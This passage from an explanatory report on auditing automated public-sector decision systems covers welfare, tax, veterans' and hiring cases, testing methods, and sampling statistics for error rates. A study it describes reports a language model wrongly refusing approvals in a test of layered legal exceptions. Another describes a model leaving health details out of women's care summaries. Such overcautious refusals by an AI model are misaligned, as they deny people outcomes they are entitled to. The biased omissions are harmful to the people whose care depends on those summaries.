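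A technical fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so the tool displayed wrong scores for some families. Most of these were close to the correct score, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with workers' decisions in 11,802 referrals where workers had a choice.

Workers did not follow the displayed score blindly. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. If they had relied on the score alone, these rates would have been similar. The additional investigations seem to have been worthwhile. After visiting, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families in this range whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

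Workers were less successful when the score was too high. A clear difference appeared only in the top range, where they investigated 66% of all calls marked as mandatory and 57% of those marked by mistake. Neither this result nor the one for underestimated scores shows how often workers detected errors, because a family whose correct score was just below the threshold may still have needed a visit, and workers could decline a call for reasons unrelated to the score. The study was also retrospective, so it can't establish which features of the workplace led to the overrides.

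De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several explanations. The workers heard the caller's account, which did not pass through the model. They could also open the administrative records, where a family's history was still correct even when the tool had read it as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the score. The researchers wondered whether people hired later would do as well.

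Officials in many other systems lack these advantages. A Robodebt officer looking at an averaged income often had no payslip to compare it with. A VA rater can open the full file, but has a summary that makes doing so seem less necessary. The hotline tool displayed only a score, without an explanation or the underlying data. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that showing the data might have helped workers spot the fault, but might also have discouraged them from looking at the original records.

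Even good overrides did not fix the database queries. A worker who investigated a family despite a low score may have protected a child, but the tool would make the same mistake with the next family. To stop a fault like this, somebody has to notice a pattern in the overrides or report the strange scores, and the agency has to investigate, which it may not do. In 2020, an analyst's defect report was closed without action.

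### Child Benefit and the missing payroll check

A British case shows what can happen when an agency's staff still make the decisions but the agency removes their evidence. Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families, and claimants generally have to live in the UK. The tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), sent claimants' details to the Home Office to find people who had emigrated and were still claiming. The Home Office matched the details against airline data and sent back those of people who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

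HMRC knew the travel data could not establish where somebody lived, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The airline records included people who had booked a journey and then cancelled it, and missed the return journeys of people who flew out but came home by ferry or across the land border into Northern Ireland. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore checked payroll records for signs of continuing UK employment before contacting anyone.

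HMRC had planned to use experienced staff for the wider rollout, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. The payroll check required judgement about matters such as gaps in pay and international employers. HMRC considered it too complicated for the temporary staff and moved it to the end of the process. Staff made this decision at a workshop in May 2025, and an internal audit later found that it had received too little scrutiny.

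From August to October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and immediately suspended the payments. It told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making and that a member of staff had to suspend each payment manually. Those staff had the authority to leave a payment in place, but a family that had emigrated could look the same in the airline data as one that had come home by ferry. The temporary staff no longer checked payroll records first, which might have helped them distinguish the two.

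The National Audit Office compared the results of the pilot and the rollout as they stood in April 2026:

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet resolved | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| All matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |

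The suspensions were justified for the 38% of claimants who turned out to be ineligible, but 59% were either eligible or cleared by the later payroll check. HMRC had used payroll records to clear people before stopping their money in the pilot, but in the rollout 5,327 families lost their payments before this check.

The missing check explains only part of the difference. Among the cases that payroll records did not clear, about 48% in the rollout proved eligible, compared with 39% in the pilot. HMRC attributed the change in results to its decision, after problems emerged, to let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The National Audit Office agreed that this probably made it easier to pass, so the 59% may include some people who had left.

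The rollout also used five years of travel data instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. HMRC had not planned this and discovered it only after the rollout began. The share of claimants that the Home Office matched had stayed about the same, so HMRC had no reason from that figure to look further. The longer period made the system more likely to flag a parent for an absence that ended before the child was born. Comparing the end of the absence with the child's date of birth could have exposed that mistake.

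HMRC learned of the wider problem largely from the people it had affected. From early October, their calls rose faster than the number of open enquiries, and journalists and members of Parliament raised cases later that month. Child Benefit complaints overall did not rise. HMRC then acted within two to four weeks. It trained the temporary staff to do a simpler payroll check and reinstated 5,327 payments by mid-November. When it restarted the programme in March 2026, it put the payroll check back at the beginning and gave people at least a month to reply before suspending payment.

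The families noticed because their payments stopped. If the same faulty match had reduced each payment by a pound or two, far fewer people would have called, and caseworkers would have had no more evidence than before.

### The dispute over veterans' claims tools

In 2026, VA and its employees gave very different accounts of the department's claims software. Margarita Devlin, a senior benefits official, told a House committee in April that the Automated Decision Support tool "does not make any decisions and will not deny a claim". Her colleague Sandra Flint added that if the tool appeared to have missed some of a veteran's data, the decision-maker could find it. VA also pointed to rising accuracy. NOTUS reported that, by VA's public figures, about 83% of claims were free of error, up from a low of around 79% in 2024.

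Employees emphasised the quality of the software's output. According to AFGE, an automated system can take 15 to 30 days to read private medical records before any claims processor reads them. It sometimes lists the wrong conditions, adds information about conditions the veteran has not claimed, or marks a claim as ready for a rating when it is not. The union argued that processors would have saved time by reading the records and entering the information themselves. It also described one processor who needed ten workarounds in the main claims system for certain types of claim. At the July hearing, Representative Nikki Budzinski said that the tools' mistakes had made examiners feel more like an "unpaid software tester", FedScoop reported.

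Both accounts can be largely true. VA was describing what raters have the authority to do, while the employees were describing the evidence and time they have to do it. A rater may be allowed to search for a missing record but have a quota that discourages it. Both sides also have interests to protect. VA wants to show that it can process claims faster without losing accuracy, and the union is in a legal dispute with VA over its decision to end their labour agreements. The mistakes in the union's statement are also ones that processors noticed, so they show that frontline review catches some errors and that this takes time, but not how many errors it misses.

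VA's accuracy figures should in principle cover the missed errors, but they depend on how thoroughly its reviewers check. Lisa Van Haeren, who directs audits and evaluations for the department's inspector general, told NOTUS that VA uses a limited checklist and that her office finds a higher error rate. The figures also combine claims processed with and without the tool. The rise from 79% to 83% could reflect better software or the growing experience of the thousands of processors VA hired after Congress expanded benefits in 2022.

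## Technical tests of code, data and outputs

An official who finds a mistake in a finished claim may not be able to tell whether it came from an employee, a faulty record or the software. Auditors can more easily find the source if they examine the system as well as its decisions. A technical audit needs a stated standard, such as a statute or a maximum error rate. Without one, auditors can describe what the software does but can't judge whether it is wrong.

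Agencies also use impact assessments, compliance checklists and accuracy tests, none of which can replace a technical audit. In an impact assessment, officials predict whom a system might harm and plan safeguards, usually before launch. They use a checklist to confirm that the agency has the required documents, logs and procedures. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires technical documentation and risk management for high-risk systems. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), outside assessors check some of these systems by examining their documentation and development, and often by testing them. Assessors who read only the documentation could approve a system that meets every procedural requirement but calculates benefits wrongly.

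A developer's accuracy test compares outputs with answers the developer has chosen. If those answers are past decisions, a model that repeats past mistakes will score well. The National Audit Office has warned that developers of machine-learning models often focus on numerical performance and neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness.

### What auditors can find with different kinds of access

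| Access | What an auditor can do | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Compare the agency's description of its rules with the law | Whether the software follows the description |
| Outputs | Submit invented cases and compare the results | Errors in real records, and often the cause of a wrong result |
| Case data | Compare real decisions with the facts on file and across groups | Facts that nobody recorded |
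| Code | Find the rule that produces an error | Whether the data are right and how staff use the output |

More technical access isn't always more useful. An auditor with an accurate description of Robodebt and a copy of the social security law could have found the legal error without seeing the code. With the code but not the law, the auditor would have found only that the program divided income by 26 correctly. Access to the case data would have allowed an auditor to compare averaged income with payslips for people who had sent them in.

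Even full access to a statistical model's code may not explain a result, so auditors have to rely more on outputs and case data. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, cites Casper and colleagues, who argue that testing outputs alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. They say auditors also need to see inside the model and learn how people developed and use it.

### Tracing each legal condition into code

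To trace a rule, the auditor lists every condition in the law, with the dates on which it applies, and looks for the code that implements it. The auditor then works in the other direction, looking for a legal basis for everything the code does. This usually takes a lawyer and a programmer. The trace for an invented benefit might include these entries:

| Law | Code | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Income limit of $21,000 since April | Income limit of $20,000 | Out-of-date amount |
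| No income limit for carers | Nothing | Missing exception |
| Nothing | Refuses anyone with a foreign bank account | Rule without a legal basis |

Tracing works best for finding outdated rules and misreadings of the law. It needs no case data, so an agency can do it before launch.

The relevant law may be hard to find, however. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) examines the Korean rules for classifying a company as a small or medium enterprise. To classify a company as of March 2017, a programmer needs at least five provisions from the statute, a decree, its annexes and its addenda. New size limits took effect in 2015, but an addendum outside the statute's main text let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018.

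Bae coded the rules and compared the results with the status listed companies disclosed in their annual reports. Adding a transitional provision to the code raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%. An auditor who checked the code only against the main text could have confirmed every condition and still missed the error.

Careful lawyers may also encode the same law differently. Bae cites research in which legally trained people turned parts of Australia's Copyright Act into code. Their versions diverged unless they had first agreed on the meaning of key terms.

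The length of the code is another obstacle. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenTaxSolver, a free program for US tax returns, has a tax solver of about 16,000 lines. A statistical score has no line of code for each legal condition, so the auditor can trace only the rules around it, such as the agency's threshold for opening an investigation.

Tracing also can't reveal wrong data. Even if the code that calculated Ms H's debt had matched the law, her employment dates would still have been wrong.

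### Running the same cases through a second program

Auditors can also test fixed rules by having someone who has not seen the agency's code write a second program from the law. They then run the same cases through both programs and investigate every difference. A difference means that at least one program is wrong, but it does not show which one.

Bae describes a French example in which researchers rewrote the rules for family benefits in Catala, a programming language for law. Their program matched the official benefits simulator, and the comparison revealed that OpenFisca, another program for calculating taxes and benefits, was missing a rule. This kind of test is good at finding coding slips, missing conditions and outdated amounts, including ones a person reading thousands of lines might overlook.

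Two programs can produce the same result because their programmers made the same mistake. If the second programmer had worked from the Robodebt agency's manual instead of the statute, both programs would have averaged annual income and produced identical false debts. They would also calculate the same debt for Ms H, because both would use the same wrong dates.

Bae addresses the risk of a shared misreading by comparing the program with records made by people who did not rely on the programmer's interpretation. In the Korean study, these records were disclosures covering 10,901 company-years (one company's status in one year). They also provided evidence on the disputed question of whether companies protected until March 2018 could then have a further three-year grace period. The two readings gave different answers in 189 company-years, and the disclosures supported Bae's reading in 130 of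 them.

Comparing a system's outputs with companies' records gives useful evidence of how companies applied the rule, but it can't settle what the law means, because the companies may have misread it too. The value of the comparison also depends on where the records come from. If an auditor had checked a second Robodebt program against the agency's past debts, the results would have matched closely, because the same unlawful method had produced those debts.

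### Metamorphic testing

Auditors often don't know the right answer for a test case, and working it out may take an expert hours. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking how the output changes when the input changes. For example, US tax law gives blind people a larger deduction, so a tax program should never calculate a higher tax for a blind person than for a sighted person who is identical in every other way. If it does, the program is wrong, even if the auditor doesn't know what either person should pay.

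Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, worked with tax experts to write 16 of these relations. They then tested four annual versions of OpenTaxSolver on thousands of invented taxpayers. The 2018 and 2019 versions passed every test the researchers could apply to them.

The 2020 version failed to satisfy several of the relations. One concerned a tax credit for people on low and moderate incomes, which married couples filing jointly could not receive if their income was above $56,844. Claiming the credit should not have changed the result for a couple above that limit, but it did in all 18,258 tests because the program did not check their income.

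The same version also let most married people who filed separately benefit from the credit, although they were not eligible that year. The 2021 version passed this test even though nobody had fixed the code, because the law had changed to make these people eligible. An auditor therefore has to update the relations every year to match the law, and a passed test doesn't prove that the programmers have added the missing check.

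A simple relation can miss a serious error. Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, give the example of a tax of 10% on income up to $11,600 and 12% on income above that, up to $47,150. Suppose a faulty program charges 12% on everything:

| Taxable income | Correct tax | Faulty program |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $5,000 | $500 | $600 |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | $1,200 |
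| $20,000 | $2,168 | $2,400 |
| $25,000 | $2,768 | $3,000 |

The faulty program passes a test that checks whether tax rises with income. A stricter test checks whether an extra $5,000 of income adds more tax above the threshold than below it. The correct tax rises by $500 between the first two rows and by $600 between the last two, but the faulty program adds $600 both times, so it fails.

Even the stricter relation misses some errors. If a programmer typed the threshold as $10,600 instead of $11,600, the tax would still rise by $500 and then by $600. The program would pass the test but wrongly add $20 to the tax of everyone who earned at least $11,600. Metamorphic testing is better at finding missing conditions and incorrectly structured rules than at finding slightly wrong amounts, which a second program would catch.

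Metamorphic testing could have exposed the error in Robodebt. In the earlier example, a person earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then spent 13 fortnights on benefit with no income. Suppose the auditor raises the pay for the working half to A$2,400. Under the law, entitlement depends on income in each fortnight, so this should not change what the person owes for the time on benefit. Under averaging, however, the income attributed to each benefit fortnight rises from A$1,000 to A$1,200, and the false debt grows from A$5,850 to A$6,500. To detect the error, the auditor needs to know the fortnightly rule but doesn't need a payslip.

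### Changing one personal attribute

An auditor can test for discrimination by changing one personal attribute, such as gender, while keeping the rest of the case the same. If the output changes for no legitimate reason, the attribute has influenced it.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, applied this test to summaries of social care records. Social workers at a London local authority had written the original notes, which described the needs of older people. Rickman used a language model to swap the person's gender in a copy of each note. He removed notes that would not make sense after the swap, such as those about a mastectomy, and checked that the sentences and word counts in each pair matched.

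This left 617 pairs. Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, which produced 29,616 summaries. Rickman compared their tone, the topics they covered and the words they used.

Summaries by Google's Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health for men than for women (15,065 against 14,391) and about 8% more about mental health, although the original notes had used these words equally for both. The word "complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women, often in the phrase "complex medical history". In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any of the measures.

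These omissions are subtle errors because a care manager could notice the difference only by seeing the man's version, which wouldn't exist if a researcher hadn't made it.

Gemma seems to have left information out of women's summaries rather than inventing problems for men. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and, across all four models, found only 18 cases in which a summary contained a diagnosis that was not in the notes.

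Rickman did not test whether the summaries changed anyone's care, but argued that they could, because councils allocate care according to need. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the notes were no longer than 500 words, whereas a full care record can cover decades. Other researchers found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content, so a model that passes a bias test on care notes may still show bias on an agency's own files.

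The measuring tools need testing too. Rickman discarded one program that scores a text's tone because it scored the original notes differently when only the gender had changed.

Swapping an attribute misses errors that affect both versions equally. If a model leaves the same diagnosis out of the man's summary and the woman's, the two summaries will match. The test also misses bias that was already in the file, for instance if social workers had written less about women's pain. A model that ignores ethnicity may still use a postcode closely associated with it, so changing the recorded ethnicity would not change the output.

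### Comparing groups

Auditors can look for these indirect effects by comparing how the system treats groups of real people. The selection rate is the share of a group that the system selects, for example for a job shortlist or an investigation. Auditors can calculate it without knowing whether any decision was right. To compare error rates, they need a reference judgement of the right decision in each case, which usually comes from re-reviewing a sample.

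A common measure is the disparate impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of a reference group. If an agency shortlists 6% of women and 10% of men, the ratio is 0.6. US employment guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This threshold is only a rule of thumb, and Galdón-Clavell notes that EU and Spanish law have no equivalent.

Comparing groups can reveal errors that are visible only across many cases, and it sometimes points to a poor proxy. It can't show that a difference is unlawful or what caused it. It also misses errors that affect everyone equally, such as underpaying every claimant by $19 a week.

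### An audit of Barcelona's employment agency

Galdón-Clavell used group comparisons to audit Barcelona Activa, a city agency that matches job seekers with employers. The data covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022.

The agency's process has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst chooses search terms. The analyst then searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, which returns a list of matching candidates. The analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer decides whom to hire. TalentClue's owner did not tell the agency or the auditors how the platform matches and ranks people.

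Overall, the results looked fair. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The shortlists looked less even once Galdón-Clavell divided the vacancies by salary, hours and age:

| Group compared | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jobs paying €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Jobs paying over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
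| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

Women also matched with vacancies whose minimum salary was on average €1,147 lower than for men, and a gap remained within 15 of 20 sectors. The data contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach older people or screened them out, or somebody may have removed them when preparing the data.

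Galdón-Clavell argues that the system would have passed an audit of overall hiring rates. She points to New York City, which requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Researchers who checked 391 employers there found that 5% had published an audit, and 96% of the published audits reported passing ratios. But employers with poor results may have been less likely to publish.

Someone testing TalentClue alone could also have broken the results down by salary, so an audit of overall rates is not quite the same as an audit of the model. But that test would have missed the fall in women's share in real estate and architecture, from 27.0% of the candidates on the matched lists to 14.6% of those on the shortlists. The fall came after the platform had matched candidates, when analysts chose whom to put forward. The test also could not have shown which search terms the analysts used or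 who never registered.

The audit can't establish how much of the difference was unjustified. The data did not include candidates' skills, qualifications or experience, and 24% of the records did not list gender. Analysts kept no record of their search terms or their reasons for rejecting people. The same person can also appear in many pairings, so the statistical tests may make the differences look more certain than they are.

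An audit's findings would also have depended on the year it examined, because the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates for both groups fell over the same period, possibly because more people were competing for each vacancy, so the narrower gap may not mean that the process had become fairer.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

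Amsterdam tested a welfare model for bias before launch, corrected the bias it found, and then saw a different bias appear in live use. The city intended the model, Smart Check, to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find more applications with serious errors. The city found no wrongdoing in more than half of its existing investigations.

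For the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), journalists obtained several versions of the model and the results of its tests. The city's data scientists had trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and likely proxies for them, such as postcodes. The team chose a type of model whose predictions are relatively easy to follow.

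The city defined a fair model as one that wrongly flags people from different groups at similar rates. In May 2022, the first version failed this test. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, even though it had no direct information about either characteristic.

The team also tested the existing process, which agencies rarely do. It found that caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

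To correct the model, the team changed the weight of past cases in its training data. Applicants with a non-Western nationality who had made significant errors now counted for less, and those with a Western nationality counted for more. The model then wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at equal rates. Internal tests also indicated that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The city then ran a live pilot in 2023, in which Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 applications that caseworkers also reviewed. The model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at identifying applications that deserved investigation. It was again biased, but now against Dutch nationals and women, whom it wrongly flagged more often. The journalists found that it was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a group the city had not checked.

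One possible reason is that the team trained and corrected the model on people whom the city had already chosen to investigate. In the pilot, it scored ordinary applicants, who may have differed in ways the earlier data did not capture. Chance may also have contributed. An advisory council of welfare recipients and advocates put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%, or only about 48 of the 1,600. Serious errors of other kinds were presumably more common, but dividing them by nationality and gender would still leave small groups.

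Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. He and others wanted about another year to test and improve it. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later explained that he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city estimated that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

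In March 2022, the advisory council had asked the city to stop the experiment, arguing that it affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate given how few applications were fraudulent. A lower error rate would not fully answer that objection. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had also warned that balancing the results for migrants as a whole could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

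Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, was concerned that by stopping the pilot, the city had gone back to caseworkers whose decisions its own tests had found to be biased, without correcting that bias. This is a good argument for auditing the caseworkers, but not a strong one for keeping Smart Check, which was no more accurate and had a similar bias.

The pilot probably prevented a larger failure. If the city had relied on the tests before launch, it would have introduced a model that appeared accurate and balanced but was neither, as the city found by running it alongside caseworkers on live applications.

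### Using language models to check code and decisions

Writing a second program by hand is expensive, but language models may make it much cheaper. Han and colleagues gave models US tax forms and their instructions and had them write code for each line. Their system ran the code on completed returns, found the lines where the code gave the wrong amount, and had the model rewrite only those parts. They then tested the finished programs on returns that accountants had written separately.

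| Share of returns entirely correct | GPT-6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model calculates the return directly | 38% | 40% |
| Model calculates with web search | 66% | 64% |
| Model writes a program in one attempt | 95% | 52.5% |
| Model corrects the program using general feedback | 100% | 95% |
| Model corrects individual lines | 100% | 85% |

Checking the code against worked examples clearly helped, although correcting individual lines was not always the best approach. The percentages are consistent with testing direct calculation on 50 returns and the programs on 40, so the two sets of results may not be exactly comparable.

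An agency could use a program like this as its independent implementation if it had reliable worked examples. But Han and colleagues chose forms and instructions because they need less interpretation than statutes. If a form misstates the law, the program will repeat the mistake.

Bae had four language models write rules for Korean company status from different selections of legal text. In the main comparison, no way of selecting the text was better across all four models. In further analysis, supplying the right provisions seemed to help more when Bae graded the rules against his own reading of the law than against the companies' disclosures. This difference came partly from his test design, but it suggests that an agency that writes its own answer key may overestimate how accurately a model's rules reflect the law.

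*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to check individual cases against legal text. It turns each provision into code and a list of factual questions. In one example, a Korean agency passed facial data to contractors in June 2020 but did not publish the details until October 2021. A language model working without the code classified the agency as compliant because it had published the details. The new system's questions covered the dates, and it detected the violation.

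Kim and colleagues tested the system on EU and Korean rules about AI and data protection. It scored 3.1 to 12.3 points higher than competing methods on F1, a measure out of 100 that falls when a system misses violations or raises false alarms. In two further tests, on US telemarketing and tax law, the gains in accuracy were only 1.3 and 1.4 points. The system also uses a language model to check code written by a language model, so a misreading could pass both steps.

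According to *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), GPT-4o, an older model, struggled to find a known inconsistency in US tax law without expert guidance. Newer models are far more capable, but if one confirms an error that an auditor already suspects, the auditor still can't assume it would have found the error alone.

A model's performance can also change between audits. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on rules with several layers of exceptions, such as "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 questions about an invented spacecraft law. When retested ten times on each of the seven questions it had got wrong, it failed all 70 attempts. All seven errors were wrongful refusals.

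A prompt telling the model to consider each exception separately reduced these wrongful refusals from seven to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals. By April, most of the original errors had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells a rule-based alternative, and that product's perfect score shows only that it follows the rules its makers wrote. Changes in the models are still a practical problem for auditors, who would need to regularly rerun a fixed set of test cases, even when the supplier has not announced an update.

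## Estimating error rates by re-reviewing a sample of decisions

Technical tests can show that a system makes a mistake, but they rarely show how many people received a wrong decision because of it. To estimate that number, an agency or an outside auditor can draw a random sample of past decisions and have qualified reviewers decide each case again. The share of sampled decisions that conflict with the reviewers' judgement estimates the error rate among all the decisions.

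A random sample of decisions is not skewed towards certain kinds of error, as appeals and complaints are. An overpayment that nobody has questioned is as likely to be selected as a refusal that ended in court.

The reviewers need the full file, and it helps if they reach their own decision before seeing the system's decision, because automation bias can affect them too. They may also have to collect missing evidence, such as the payslips that many Robodebt files lacked.

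### How large a sample needs to be

Suppose a share p of all decisions are wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen decision is right is 1 − p, and the chance that all n decisions in a sample are right is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n:

| Decisions sampled | If 5% are wrong | If 1% are wrong | If 0.1% are wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
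| 160 | over 99% | 80% | 15% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 95% |

A sample of 160 decisions has an 80% chance of revealing an error that affects 1% of decisions, but only a 15% chance of revealing one that affects 0.1%. Even the lower rate would mean 3,000 wrong decisions among the three million claims that VA processed in fiscal year 2025. The figures in the table hold only if reviewers recognise every error in the sample. If they notice only half, the chance of finding an error that affects 1% of decisions falls to 55%.

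When reviewers find no errors, the rule of three gives a rough upper limit for the error rate, at 95% confidence, of 3 divided by the number of decisions reviewed. The 3 comes from setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of finding no errors in n decisions when the error rate is p, to 5% and solving for p. For 160 decisions, the limit is about 1.9%, or nearly one wrong decision in 50. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for side effects that a trial did not detect, but also tells researchers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If an agency's reviewers notice only half of all errors, the limit doubles to about 3.8%.

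When reviewers find errors, they can calculate a confidence interval, a range that reflects how much the result could vary from sample to sample. If they drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true error rate. Larger samples give narrower intervals, but an auditor needs about four times as many decisions to halve the width. For example, if reviewers find errors in 10% of 160 decisions, the 95% interval runs from roughly 5% to 15%. With 640 decisions, it runs from about 8% to 12%.

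### The 2026 audit of automated death benefits

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays a monthly benefit to the survivors of veterans who died from an injury or illness connected with their service. Its software extracts data from the application and the death certificate, applies fixed rules, and can grant the benefit and notify the survivor without involving an employee. Claims it can't grant go to staff. In April 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General published its review of the automated grants from September 2023 to August 2024.

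Early tests had suggested that mistakes were more likely when high blood pressure, or hypertension, had caused or contributed to the death. These cases made up only 1,003 of the 8,488 grants, so a simple random sample of 160 would have included about 19 of them. To examine more, the inspectors stratified the sample by dividing the grants into two groups, or strata, and drawing 80 cases from each.

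A stratified sample needs weights because a case from a small stratum represents fewer decisions than one from a large stratum. Here, each hypertension case represented about 12 decisions and each other case about 89. These weights account for the exclusion of grants outside the review's scope, which reduced the estimated population to about 8,119.

The inspectors found payment errors in nine of the 160 cases. Their totals imply that five were in the hypertension stratum and four in the other, since no other split gives their estimate of 418:

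| Cause of death | Grants in scope (estimated) | Cases reviewed | Payment errors found | Decisions per case | Estimated payment errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hypertension | about 990 | 80 | 5 | 12.4 | 62 |
| Other | about 7,130 | 80 | 4 | 89.1 | 356 |
| Total | about 8,120 | 160 | 9 | | 418 |

The estimated error rate is 5.1%, close to the 5.6% from dividing nine by 160. Weighting made little difference because the two strata had similar error rates. If all nine errors had been hypertension cases, however, the estimated number of errors would have been about 111, and if none had been, about 802.

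The estimate is uncertain because it depends on so few errors. The 90% confidence interval runs from 124 to 713 decisions, or from 1.5% to 8.8%. A simple random sample of 160 with the same error rate would have given a margin of about 230 decisions either way instead of 294. The inspectors accepted a less precise estimate for the whole programme to learn more about hypertension.

In the main text, they reported a minimum instead of the estimate, writing that at least 2% of decisions had payment errors, based on a lower limit of 189. This limit is higher than 124, the bottom of the interval, because it has a 10% risk of being above the true number rather than a 5% risk. They also estimated improper payments at $6.7 million but reported a minimum of $2.7 million. Reporting a minimum is a cautious way to support an accusation, but anyone who reads 2% as the error rate will think payment errors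 are less than half as common as the sample suggests.

Some of the errors were overpayments, such as benefits the software granted for deaths from conditions unrelated to military service, or without verifying that the claimant was eligible. In other cases it set the wrong start date or left out an extra payment for a caregiver. The $2.7 million figure includes underpayments too, although WFDD (2026), a US public radio station, described all of it as overpayments.

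Because the inspectors sampled only grants, their results don't measure wrongful refusals. An earlier audit of the same automation system, VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates*, included refusals. Inspectors reviewed a sample of 150 claims for burial costs and estimated that 83% of claims contained an error and 16% led to an underpayment. The software handled 90% of burial allowances and 95% of plot allowances correctly, but it got 79% of claims for transporting the veteran's remains wrong, often by refusing them when it should have passed them to an employee.

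### Defective reasons and notices

The inspectors found other deficiencies in nearly all the death-benefit decisions, although the evidence supported granting the benefit in most cases:

| Deficiency | Cases out of 160 | Estimate for all grants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decision did not list the evidence properly | 160 | 8,119 |
| Decision lacked a long-form explanation | 159 | 8,107 |
| Letter omitted findings in the survivor's favour | 145 | 7,166 |
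| Internal code sheet was in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 |

These deficiencies differ in importance. The law requires VA to summarise the evidence, but most decisions listed only the death certificate, and many left out the evidence that the claimant was the surviving spouse. The law also requires VA to state findings in the claimant's favour, such as a connection between the death and military service. These findings bind officials who review the claim later, so leaving them out could hurt a survivor whose payments are currently correct. The order of entries on the code sheet, an internal summary of the veteran's disabilities and service, does not affect what anyone receives.

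When every sampled decision has a defect, an auditor can apply the rule of three in reverse. If all 160 sampled decisions failed the evidence requirement, at most about 1.9% of the population, or 152 decisions, could have met it. The inspectors used a more exact method and got nearly the same result, at least 7,969 defective decisions.

The software wrote every letter from the same rules, so a lawyer could have noticed the missing findings by comparing a single letter with the statute. But the payment errors affected only some cases, so the inspectors needed the large sample to find them and estimate how common they were.

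### VA's own checks and its response

VA already reviewed the quality of its automated decisions, but with a narrower checklist than it used for decisions by employees. For employees' decisions, reviewers check whether the claims processor gathered the right evidence, summarised it fully and reached an appropriate decision. For automated decisions, they mainly check whether the software extracted data correctly, followed its programmed requirements and was right to grant the benefit. The automation checklist doesn't cover favourable findings, the list of evidence or the written explanation, so a reviewer could complete it correctly and still pass a letter that broke the law. Two other kinds of review, one after software updates and the other in response to trends, produced no recommendations for improving the automation during the audit period.

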